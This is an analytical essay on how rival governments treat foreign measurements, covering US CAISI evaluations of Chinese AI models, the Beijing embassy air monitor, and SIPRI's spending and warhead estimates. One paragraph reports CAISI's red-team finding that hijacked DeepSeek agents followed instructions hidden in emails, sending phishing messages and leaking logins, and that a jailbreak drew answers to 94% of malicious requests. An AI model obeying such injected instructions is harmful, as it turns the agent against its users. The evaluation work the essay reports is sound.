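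Malaysia is a non-aligned country with close technical ties to China. According to 姚 and colleagues, the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open-weight model, and a national AI platform adapts models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Malaysian government has therefore accepted Chinese technology in a sensitive area, but this does not show whether it believes Chinese or American estimates of who is ahead in AI. A country can easily buy technology from one side while reading the other side's statistics.

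## American government tests of Chinese models, and Beijing's answers

CAISI published a comparison of Chinese and American models on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

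Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said American AI dominated and relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His language matched CAISI's orders, which include assessing "adversary AI systems" and looking for malign foreign influence in them. President Trump's AI Action Plan also requires CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. A Chinese official therefore had a reason to distrust the evaluation before reading its scores.

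### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

How far behind DeepSeek looks depends on which American model it is compared with. In December 2025, as part of a test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI (2025) published scores on eight benchmarks for most of the same models. DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 on all eight. But it beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the table, on six and lost only on the two cyber benchmarks. In software engineering it solved 54.8% of tasks, against 42.6% for gpt-oss. Lutnick's phrase "DeepSeek trailing far behind" is a fair description of the gap to America's best closed models, but not of the gap to gpt-oss.

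CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

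CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Unlike the software tests, which a program either passes or fails, this measurement required someone to choose the narratives and decide which were misleading, and a US government agency did both. Beijing could therefore dispute the list even if it accepted the count. But a biased list alone would not easily explain some of the results. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% in English, and a slanted list should have raised both scores.

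### Eight months behind

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported on 1 May that it was the most capable Chinese model so far, but about eight months behind the leading American models.

To estimate how many months DeepSeek V4 trailed American models, CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the model's chance of success depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and expressed ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving,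 GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then looked for an older American model with about the same ability as DeepSeek V4 and found GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own technical report had been much more flattering. On the benchmarks it included, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

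| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 71% | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 79% | 20% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 78% | 10% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 81% | 10% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 74% | 79% | 10% |
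| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 96% | 10% |
| Three school and student maths contests | Yes | 96–97% | 96–100% | 20% |

The weights in the last column follow from CAISI's rule that the five subject areas count equally, as do the benchmarks within each area. DeepSeek V4 did badly on three of the nine benchmarks, and those three carry half the weight. With these weights, GPT-5.5 leads by an average of 20 percentage points. Removing the two benchmarks that are not public and weighting the four remaining areas equally reduces the lead to about 13 points. These averages are only a rough guide, because CAISI worked from individual tasks, but they show how much of the result outsiders cannot check.

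CAISI keeps some tests private, as Epoch did with FrontierMath's problems, to keep the answers out of training data. A model that does much better on public tests than on private ones may have been trained on the answers. However, DeepSeek V4's widest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so leaked questions cannot be the whole explanation. The model may be worse at long, multi-step tasks.

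A sceptic could also object that CAISI built both PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond itself. It estimated DeepSeek V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the tasks, so a fifth of the total rests on a partial test. CAISI committed to the benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have chosen them because DeepSeek failed them. A sceptic could still question whether hacking should count for as much as all of mathematics.

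In 2025, CAISI reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. In 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had little to gain politically by publishing the 2026 finding after Lutnick's speech about American dominance, so its publication is some evidence that the staff report what they measure.

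### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The lag seemed to shrink over the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it.

But GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 on all seven benchmarks outside cyber. CAISI still matched DeepSeek V4 to an American model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from December. GLM-5.2 was better at cyber tasks, which explains part of the difference. CAISI had also changed its tests. The GLM-5.2 scores leave out ARC-AGI-2, which was one of DeepSeek V4's worst results and made up a fifth of its total, and they include a second cyber benchmark. So the gap may have fallen from eight months to six as much because of the changed tests as because of Chinese progress.

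Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, then cast doubt on whether Chinese models lagged American ones at all. It beat the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI in the evaluator Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the lag was six to 12 months.

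A week later CAISI and Britain's AISI published a joint test of cyber skills alone, which gave a very different impression (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. Both results can be right, since building a web page and breaking into a browser are different skills. The test was also preliminary. CAISI and AISI ran it before Moonshot released the weights, and they based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark. Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 465* that AISI planned to put the model through its usual cyber tests once the weights were public.

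The joint test gave no overall figure for the lag in months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months and thought it was at least four.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in September, and CAISI published an assessment of its cyber abilities on the 17th (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Two months later, in a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party noted that an American developer had found GLM-5.3 comparable at building cyber exploits to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from five months before. The committees concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. However, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are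 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Lutnick warned against Chinese models in 2025 because they were weak, and the committees did so in 2026 because they were strong. A reader in Beijing who wanted to correct for American bias would therefore not know whether to adjust the estimated lag up or down.

### Eight months, seven months and 2.7%

Epoch AI also measures the lag in months, using an index of capability that combines many benchmarks. It checks how long each Chinese model took to reach a level an American model had already reached. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier over that period was American.

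Epoch's estimate of a seven-month lag and CAISI's of eight months are effectively the same. The best American score on Epoch's index rose from about 147 in April 2025 to 154 in November, or roughly one point a month. Epoch's estimates for the leading Chinese models of late 2025 have margins of about two to four points on either side. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. A three-point error equals about three months, so neither organisation can measure a single model's lag to the nearest month. Epoch's figure is also an average over several years, while CAISI's is for spring 2026.

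The Chinese press likes to quote the third figure, Stanford's 2.7%. It also comes from Arena, where users see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Arena turns these votes into scores. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

That percentage has no direct meaning. Arena's scores, like CAISI's, use a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, and only the difference between two scores matters:

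chance that users prefer the leader = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any prediction. The scores would then be 2,503 and 2,464, and the American lead would be 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 8.4%. Either way, users would still prefer the American model in 56 comparisons out of 100. Calculating a percentage lead from CAISI's scores would be the same mistake, and would put GPT-5.5 more than 57% ahead of DeepSeek V4.

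Arena's 56% figure shows that people who ask both models the same question barely favour the American one. This is compatible with a lag of eight months, because most people ask questions that both models can answer well, whereas CAISI and Epoch include tasks hard enough to separate them. Arena's scores are useful to an official who wants to know whether Chinese chatbots can compete for ordinary customers, but of little use to one who is worried about cyberattacks.

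Such percentages still appear. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to about 3%, "the lowest on record", from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Those figures came from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the American financial-data company. The article also gives Stanford's figure of 2.7% for March. If the two sources measured the same thing, the gap would have more than tripled between March and May, and October's figure would not be a record. The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who put the gap at two to three months, close to what DeepSeek's own tests implied.

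### What outsiders can rerun

Because the Chinese models are open-weight, a government that doubts CAISI's results can check many of them. CAISI downloaded the models' weights from Hugging Face, a public website, and ran them on rented servers with the developers' recommended settings, rather than using Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services. It first reproduced some of the developers' published scores to make sure it had set the models up properly. CAISI used Z.ai's special prompt for maths questions, even though GLM-5.2's maths scores would have been 5–10% lower without it.

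Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026 and found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Beijing may not consider Japan neutral, because Japan is an American ally, but Chinese, Indian or Brazilian researchers could download the same model and test it themselves.

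Chinese laboratories could not repeat all of the tests, because PortBench is private, as are CAISI's tests of hijacking and of how models respond to dangerous requests about biology and hacking. The American models' results are even harder to check. For the tests of ability, OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI versions with some safeguards switched off, while the public versions may refuse to write an exploit. Mythos Preview, which had the highest score on the browser benchmark in the GLM-5.2 assessment, was not on general release. A Chinese laboratory could therefore confirm how well GLM-5.2 did but not the size of the American lead, which the two governments dispute.

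In the safeguard tests, by contrast, CAISI left the American models' protections on, including filters that run outside the model. It compared them with Chinese weights running on its own servers, so it did not test any filters that Z.ai adds to its online service. CAISI acknowledged that online services might give different results. The comparison is reasonable for someone who plans to download the model, but unfair to Z.ai for someone who uses its website.

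An honest repeat of a test will not give exactly the same score. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser benchmark in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in CAISI's joint test with AISI later that month. If a Chinese laboratory got 27%, that would not show that anyone had cheated.

### Accusations of copying

Beijing has replied directly to one American accusation, that Chinese companies distilled American models without permission. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and developers often do it with their own models. The White House made the accusation early in 2026, and American officials threatened investigations and sanctions after Kimi K3 appeared in July.

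China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless and "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". It also said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models and that American multinationals regard the technique as normal. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, noted that the ministry was denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone distils.

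In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies and the American models that each had allegedly copied from. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that China's AI was the result of technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. She did not address the allegations against any of the six companies. In November the House committees repeated the charge, writing that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies to harvest American models' outputs.

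In much of its statement, the commerce ministry accuses Washington of politicising trade and wanting an excuse for sanctions. This may well be true, since the House committees' recommendations include building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models and penalising those who copy. A selfish motive is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it does not show that the accusation is false.

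The ministry's one factual argument was that the accusers had ignored the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. Its reasoning was presumably that a developer cannot copy a model that is not out yet. This gives Beijing an interest in the lag being short. If Chinese models are eight months behind, as CAISI found for DeepSeek V4, their developers had plenty of time to collect answers from American models, but much less if the lag is two months. Even a short lag would not rule out copying, because a developer can add another model's answers in the last stage of training, which is far shorter than the whole process.

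Neither side has released enough evidence for outsiders to settle the dispute over distillation. American companies hold the records of who used their models, Chinese companies hold the training data, and part of the House committees' evidence is in a classified annex. Open weights do not help much, because they do not list the texts a model learned from. The ministry gave no names or evidence for its own claim that American companies distil Chinese models.

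The two sides disagree less about what Chinese models can do than their language suggests. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, said in an interview that Chinese models were broadly comparable with the best in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. His remarks, which China Daily printed in the October article, fit CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 well.

Chinese editors can also use an American finding while rejecting its source. In a 2026 report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China three to 12 months behind and asked the Commerce Department to assess every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng (2026) translated the report under a headline that presented it as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing ground. In a note, however, the editors told readers that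 the report did not represent objective facts and that its real purpose was to lobby for the suppression of China.

### The embassy's air monitor

China and the United States have had a similar argument over measurements before. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing put an air monitor on its roof and began publishing hourly readings of PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres wide that can get deep into the lungs. Beijing's official index was then based on larger particles, and it often rated the air as much better than the embassy did.

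In June 2012 Wu Xiaoqing, a vice-minister of environmental protection, told foreign embassies to stop publishing air-quality data, but the American embassy continued. He argued that the embassies were breaching the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations and Chinese rules, that a single monitor could not represent a whole city, and that it was unfair to judge a developing country by American standards. He mostly disputed the embassy's right to measure and its choice of standards, and said little about the instrument's accuracy.

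China adopted a national PM2.5 standard in early 2012, and by January 2013 its own monitoring network was publishing hourly readings from 74 cities. In *PM2.5 data reliability, consistency, and air quality assessment in five Chinese cities*, Xuan Liang and colleagues (2016) compared three years of readings from American diplomatic posts and nearby Chinese stations and found that they agreed closely. In *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, Thomas Stoerk (2016) found that before 2013 Beijing had reported suspiciously many days just inside the official threshold for clean air, a pattern missing from the American embassy's data. The irregularities in Beijing's figures largely disappeared once the new measurements began.

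China could measure the same air itself, and the two sets of figures came to agree without either government trusting the other or China having to concede that the Americans had been right. Chinese laboratories can similarly check American test results for DeepSeek using its weights and the public benchmarks, but they cannot repeat the tests CAISI ran on American models with their safeguards off, or examine the account records behind the accusations of copying.

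## SIPRI: a Swedish institute's estimates of other countries' arms

China could dismiss CAISI's tests and the embassy's air monitor partly because both belonged to the US government. That objection is harder to make against the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes estimates of military spending, arms transfers and nuclear forces from Sweden, a country of about ten million people with no nuclear weapons. SIPRI's experience gives some idea of whether rivals accept unwelcome figures more readily when they come from a small country.

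### Who pays for SIPRI and who runs it

SIPRI was founded in 1966, when Sweden belonged to neither Cold War alliance. According to SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026), the institute's founders believed that more openness and "impartial, trusted analysis" would help calm international tensions.

The Swedish parliament gives SIPRI a core grant of 28.4 million kronor a year, which was about a quarter of its operating income in 2025. Another 70% came from outside funding for particular projects. The sponsors of those projects therefore matter at least as much to SIPRI's independence as the Swedish state does.

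Stefan Löfven, a former Swedish prime minister, chairs SIPRI's governing board. Six other members come from Ghana, Singapore, Egypt, France, India and the United States, and a seventh comes from both Ireland and Britain. The director, Karim Haggag, is Egyptian. SIPRI's leaders come from a much wider range of countries than those of Epoch AI or Stanford, so an Indian official may find SIPRI more legitimate. But the board has no member from China or Russia, whose governments have the most reason to dispute SIPRI's estimates.

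SIPRI works from open sources because it has no right to inspect anything or demand documents. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* ranks these sources by priority. Official data from governments comes first, including their answers to questionnaires from SIPRI and the United Nations. Next come publications that quote official data, such as those of the International Monetary Fund, and last come specialist journals and newspapers. A network of outside experts also sends data on the countries they know best, and SIPRI typically pays them $150 to $500 a year for it. Open sources are often incomplete, but a reader in Beijing can check the same documents that SIPRI used.

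SIPRI assumes that a government's figures are accurate unless it has convincing evidence otherwise. When a government releases no figures, SIPRI makes no estimate, because it does not want to put assumptions into the statistics. China's published budget leaves some things out, and SIPRI estimates that the country spends far more than it declares. North Korea publishes no figures, so its entry in the database has been blank since 2018.

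### From Beijing's budget to SIPRI's estimate

SIPRI's definition of military spending covers more than most defence budgets do. It includes military research, soldiers' pensions, military aid to other countries, and paramilitary forces that are trained and equipped to fight. To estimate China's spending, SIPRI starts with the official defence budget and adds military items that other parts of the state pay for. The political scientist Wang Shaoguang developed the method for SIPRI in 1999. In *China's military expenditure*, Perlo-Freeman gave a full breakdown for 2015.

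| Item | Billion yuan, 2015 | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Defence budget, central government | 887 | Published by China |
| Defence budget, local government | 23 | Published for earlier years, then projected |
| People's Armed Police | 156 | Published for earlier years, then projected |
| Extra military research and development | 135 | Estimated from the science budget |
| Payments to demobilised soldiers | 70 | Published up to 2012, then projected |
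| Extra military construction | 57 | Projected from a budget that China stopped publishing after 2006 |
| Arms imports | 10 | Russian export figures and SIPRI's data on arms transfers |
| The army's commercial earnings | 1 | A nominal amount |
| Total | 1,338 | |

SIPRI's additions came to about 428 billion yuan, which put its total 47% above China's official budget of 910 billion. More than half of the added money was for the People's Armed Police and demobilised soldiers, and China had published figures for both. So much of the gap came from disagreement about what counts as military spending.

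Research and development is the largest item that SIPRI has to guess. SIPRI takes the central government's science and technology budget, subtracts the spending that civilian agencies publish, and assumes that 90% of the rest is military. Its estimate for 2015 was 135 billion yuan, which implies that the undisclosed part was about 150 billion. If only half of that was military, the estimate should have been 75 billion, and SIPRI's total would fall by 60 billion, or 4.5%. So even a large error in this assumption would leave most of the gap.

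A Chinese official would have better grounds to object to the payments to demobilised soldiers. SIPRI excludes demobilisation costs from its general definition but lists "demobilization and retirement payments" among the items it adds for China. Retirement pensions belong in the definition, so part of the 70 billion yuan is justified, but the table does not separate pensions from demobilisation payments. The construction figure was also weak. SIPRI had assumed the military received 4% of a capital construction budget, and it kept raising that amount each year after China stopped publishing the budget.

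SIPRI revised the method in 2021. Tian and Su (2021), in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*, put China's 2019 spending at 1,660 billion yuan, or $240 billion, which was $21 billion less than SIPRI's previous estimate for that year. The official budget was about 1,200 billion yuan, so the revision lowered SIPRI's estimate from roughly 50% above the budget to 38% above it. SIPRI has since set several of its earlier additions to the budget to zero: subsidies to arms companies from 2010, the army's commercial earnings from 2015, arms imports from 2020 and extra construction from 2023. It has also added the coast guard, estimating its spending from the number of ships and counting half as military. That came to only 11.8 billion yuan in 2020.

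The revision is good evidence of SIPRI's independence, because an institute that wanted to make China look threatening would have been much more likely to raise its estimate than to cut it by $21 billion. SIPRI had disagreed with other Western estimates before. In an older commentary, a SIPRI researcher was "very sceptical" of claims that China spent double its official budget or more, and pointed out that SIPRI's own allowance for research was already rather large.

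### The figures for 2025

China's official defence budget for 2025 was 1.785 trillion yuan, or about $249 billion, according to Xinhua's *China to increase defense budget by 7.2 percent in 2025* (2025). SIPRI (2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion, $87 billion or 35% more than the official budget. It puts American spending at $954 billion, Russian at an estimated $190 billion and Indian at $92.1 billion, out of a world total of $2,887 billion. The United States spent 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times in 2024.

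Part of that change arises because SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the country that gives it. American spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine. A reader who saw only the ratio might think the American armed forces had shrunk.

American critics think SIPRI's figure for China's military spending is too low. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025), which does much of its work for the US military, examined the methods of SIPRI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, and recommended adding more for research and development. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites other estimates of $330–450 billion from a 2024 Pentagon report, about $235 billion from the IISS for the 2024 budget, and $700 billion from discussions in the US Senate. It gives SIPRI's estimate as $317.56 billion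 and remarks on how precise that is. The decimals are misleading, because SIPRI itself describes part of the calculation as "educated guesswork".

Another weakness is that SIPRI converts yuan to dollars at the market exchange rate, which does not fully reflect the difference in prices between China and the United States. If a soldier or a ship costs less in China, $336 billion buys more there than in the United States. Governments also differ in what they disclose, so SIPRI cannot fully apply its definition of military spending to every country. SIPRI therefore recommends its data for following one country over time and warns that it may be less suitable for close comparisons between countries.

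### What Beijing disputes and what it uses

China's defence ministry called talk of unreported military spending a "baseless fantasy", according to the South China Morning Post's *China rejects talk of 'hidden military spending' as 'baseless fantasy'*. The documents SIPRI lists for its 2021 estimate include pages on the Chinese finance ministry's website for the People's Armed Police and for science spending. The defence ministry is right that this money is not hidden, but it is outside the defence budget, and SIPRI's definition of military spending includes it.

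The dispute matters less to Beijing's case than its language suggests. Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, said in March 2026 that China spent less than 1.5% of its GDP on defence and that this was below the global average (China Daily, 2026). The official budget works out at about 1.3% of GDP, while SIPRI estimates China's spending at 1.7% and the world average at 2.5%. China could therefore accept SIPRI's estimate in full and still say that it spends a smaller share of its GDP than average.

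At least one Chinese writer, Xiao Tiefeng, has defended China's military budget using SIPRI's figures for China as well as for other countries. In an article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American think tank, he argued that spending per person was low because China had so many people. Xiao was not speaking for the government. He accepted the foreign estimate and disputed only what it meant, which China's official spokespeople avoid doing.

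SIPRI's nuclear estimates get a similar reception. In June 2025 SIPRI reported that China had 600 warheads and was adding about 100 a year, faster than any other country. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, declined to comment on the report, according to Zhao (2025), in *China reaffirms self-defense strategy against nuclear arms race*. The state-run newspaper Global Times published a stronger response by 郭 (2025), *SIPRI发布全球核力量年度报告,专家:该报告在渲染“中国军事威胁论”*. In it, Zhang Junshe, a military expert who had once visited SIPRI, accused Western institutes and media of spreading false information about a rapid Chinese build-up in order to make China give up weapons it needed for self-defence.

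The same article used SIPRI's data to show that China's arsenal was small. Even if China reached 1,500 warheads by 2035, SIPRI's highest projection, it would have only a third as many as Russia (5,459) or America (5,177), according to the article, though those totals put the share closer to 28%. 郭 presented this as something Western media had been forced to admit. The newspaper treated SIPRI's count of American and Russian warheads as reliable and its account of China's growth as propaganda, although the same researchers had produced both.

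In June 2026 a reporter asked China's defence ministry about SIPRI's newest report and about American and Japanese complaints of a secretive build-up. The ministry's spokesperson, Chen Xi, replied that "relevant parties" should stop "unfounded speculations and propaganda". He may have meant Washington and Tokyo more than SIPRI. He did not say how many warheads China has, and the government has never declared a total. Outsiders therefore have no Chinese figure to compare with SIPRI's, whereas they eventually had one for Beijing's air quality.

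### The Americans behind the warhead count

SIPRI's warhead estimates come mainly from Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in Washington. Kristensen is an associate senior fellow at SIPRI, which discloses that he also directs the FAS's Nuclear Information Project. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) also announced that its researchers had contributed to SIPRI's yearbook.

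Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in a footnote to *World nuclear forces* that SIPRI's tables summarise their more detailed work, published in an American magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and on the FAS website. SIPRI's warhead counts therefore come from their work, as Stanford's model counts come from Epoch AI's database, but SIPRI also makes figures from American publications appear Swedish.

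Kristensen and Korda estimate arsenals mainly from what is known of each country's missiles, aircraft and submarines, and from how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably made. They put China's stockpile at about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. They think China may have up to 34 warheads deployed with its forces and keeps the rest in storage.

The figure of 34 depends partly on the US government. In recent reports the Pentagon has suggested that China may put warheads on some mobile missiles during peacetime exercises, and that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. American officials also told Kristensen and Korda privately that a Chinese submarine on patrol may carry nuclear warheads. Readers can look up the Pentagon's reports, but they cannot check the intelligence behind them or the private conversations. In its 2024 yearbook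 SIPRI acknowledged that many of its assessments of China relied on Pentagon data and "must therefore be treated with caution". Newspapers seldom repeat that warning when they print the number.

Kristensen and Korda do not always accept American figures, however. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that Russia had about 4,600 warheads in its stockpile, but they thought the number was probably closer to 4,400. They also criticize the new American Sentinel missile, writing that it will cost about 81% more than planned and that Washington dismissed apparently workable and possibly far cheaper alternatives before approving it.

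A Chinese critic could make the obvious objection that Americans wrote the estimates, but 郭's article calls Kristensen only a senior researcher at SIPRI. Zhang complained about the West in general and did not mention the FAS or the Pentagon. Either the critics did not notice where the estimates come from, or they did not think it would matter to their readers.

Beijing reacts more sharply when the Pentagon publishes a similar number. In June 2025 it only declined to comment on SIPRI's estimate of 600 warheads. That December, the Pentagon reported that China's warhead stockpile was in the low 600s in 2024, according to The Standard's *China implies US hypocrisy over nuclear disarmament*. Xinhua's *Defense ministry denounces US report hyping 'China military threat'* (2025) quoted a spokesperson who expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and accused the United States of grossly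 interfering in China's internal affairs. When asked about a draft of the report, a foreign ministry spokesman said that Washington kept telling the same story as a pretext for upgrading its own nuclear forces, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 23, 2025* (2025).

The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon's report covers China's whole military and comes from the government that China is most likely to fight. Still, the Swedish name seems to make SIPRI's count less provocative, though it has not led China to accept the count.

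### Moscow, New Delhi and the United Nations

Russia and India appear to have said much less about SIPRI in public than China has. According to Chinascope, a website that follows Chinese affairs, the Russian state news agency Sputnik has cited SIPRI's figures for 2024, which gave the United States about 37% of world military spending, China 12% and Russia 5.5%. Sputnik took them from Statista, a German data company. Figures that make American spending look enormous suit Moscow, so Sputnik's use of them is little evidence that Russia trusts SIPRI.

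A Russian official's response to SIPRI's account of Russia's own budget would be a better test. SIPRI estimates that Russia spent 7.5% of its GDP on its military in 2025, and that secret items made up about 79% of its National Defence budget, up from 73% in 2024.

In India, The Wire (2026) reported SIPRI's finding that the country may now occasionally keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. SIPRI's table lists 12 such warheads. This is a sensitive claim about Indian nuclear policy, and an official denial or confirmation would reveal much about how the Indian government regards SIPRI.

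*The Security We Need*, a UN report on rebalancing military spending published in September 2025, drew extensively on SIPRI's data, according to SIPRI. China, Russia and India are UN members, but a report by UN staff does not commit them to its figures.

### After Sweden joined NATO

Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, which gave Moscow and Beijing a new reason to call SIPRI partisan. There is little sign so far that either has used it. Chinese experts were already rejecting SIPRI's warhead estimates in June 2023, when it raised its figure for China from 350 to 410, according to Global Times' *Experts refute foreign speculations, accusations about China's nuclear arsenal modernization* (2023). The complaints of 2025 and 2026 were much the same. Zhang called SIPRI Western, as he could have done before 2024, and neither he nor Chen mentioned Sweden's NATO membership. Sputnik kept quoting SIPRI's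 data after Sweden joined.

A few statements cannot prove that nothing changed, since officials may trust SIPRI less without saying so. Russia would be the better test because it regards NATO as its main opponent, but a single Sputnik story is weak evidence.

In April 2026 SIPRI criticised NATO's spending figures, writing that "independently verifying its numbers is becoming harder" because NATO does not publish detailed data. NATO's estimate of Canada's spending in 2025 was $5 billion higher than SIPRI's, and NATO did not disclose what the extra money was for. SIPRI also warned that the alliance's new spending target could encourage creative accounting, citing Italy's reported attempt to count a bridge to Sicily. These criticisms embarrassed the alliance that Sweden had joined two years before, and they were similar to SIPRI's complaints about China, whose budget it considers too opaque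 for a completely accurate estimate.

### Why people use SIPRI, and where it stops being useful

SIPRI's published methods are probably the main source of its credibility. A Chinese reader can follow the calculation from the finance ministry's tables to the final total and object to one item without rejecting the rest. The length of its spending series also helps. The data goes back to 1949 for some countries and to 1989 for China, so a ministry that wants to show a trend would need years to build a replacement.

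SIPRI's location in Sweden probably helps its legitimacy more than its credibility, as the different replies to SIPRI and the Pentagon suggest. SIPRI also tries to treat every country alike, though gaps in the published data often prevent this.

A lack of competitors explains less, at least for spending. The IISS and the Pentagon both publish estimates for China, and Chinese state media can report on military spending without SIPRI's figures. In March 2025, before SIPRI had released its figures for 2024, Xinhua reported a world total of $2.43 trillion and an American share of 40%, without naming a source. SIPRI has much less competition on warheads, because several of the nuclear powers disclose little or nothing.

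None of this would make SIPRI's figures suitable for enforcing an agreement. If China had promised to keep its 2019 military spending below $250 billion, SIPRI's old method would have shown a breach, at $261 billion, and its 2021 method would have shown compliance, at $240 billion. China's official budget, $175 billion, would have been well below the limit. SIPRI replaces all its earlier spending data every year, which is good practice for research but would not work in a treaty unless the parties had agreed in advance which edition counted.

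SIPRI also cannot check whether a missile in a silo carries a warhead, or read the secret part of Russia's budget. For many years it had better information about American and Russian strategic weapons, because the two governments declared their deployed forces to each other under the New START treaty. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so Kristensen and Korda now have to estimate those forces without the declarations.

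## The IAEA: inspection by an agency its member states govern

Unlike SIPRI, which can only estimate what a government chooses to hide, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna can send inspectors to look, because most countries have signed agreements that allow it. About 180 states belong to the IAEA, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Iran, so none of these governments can say it belongs only to other countries. They still quarrel with it, usually about what its findings mean or who runs it, and less often about the findings themselves.

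### From a declaration to a finding

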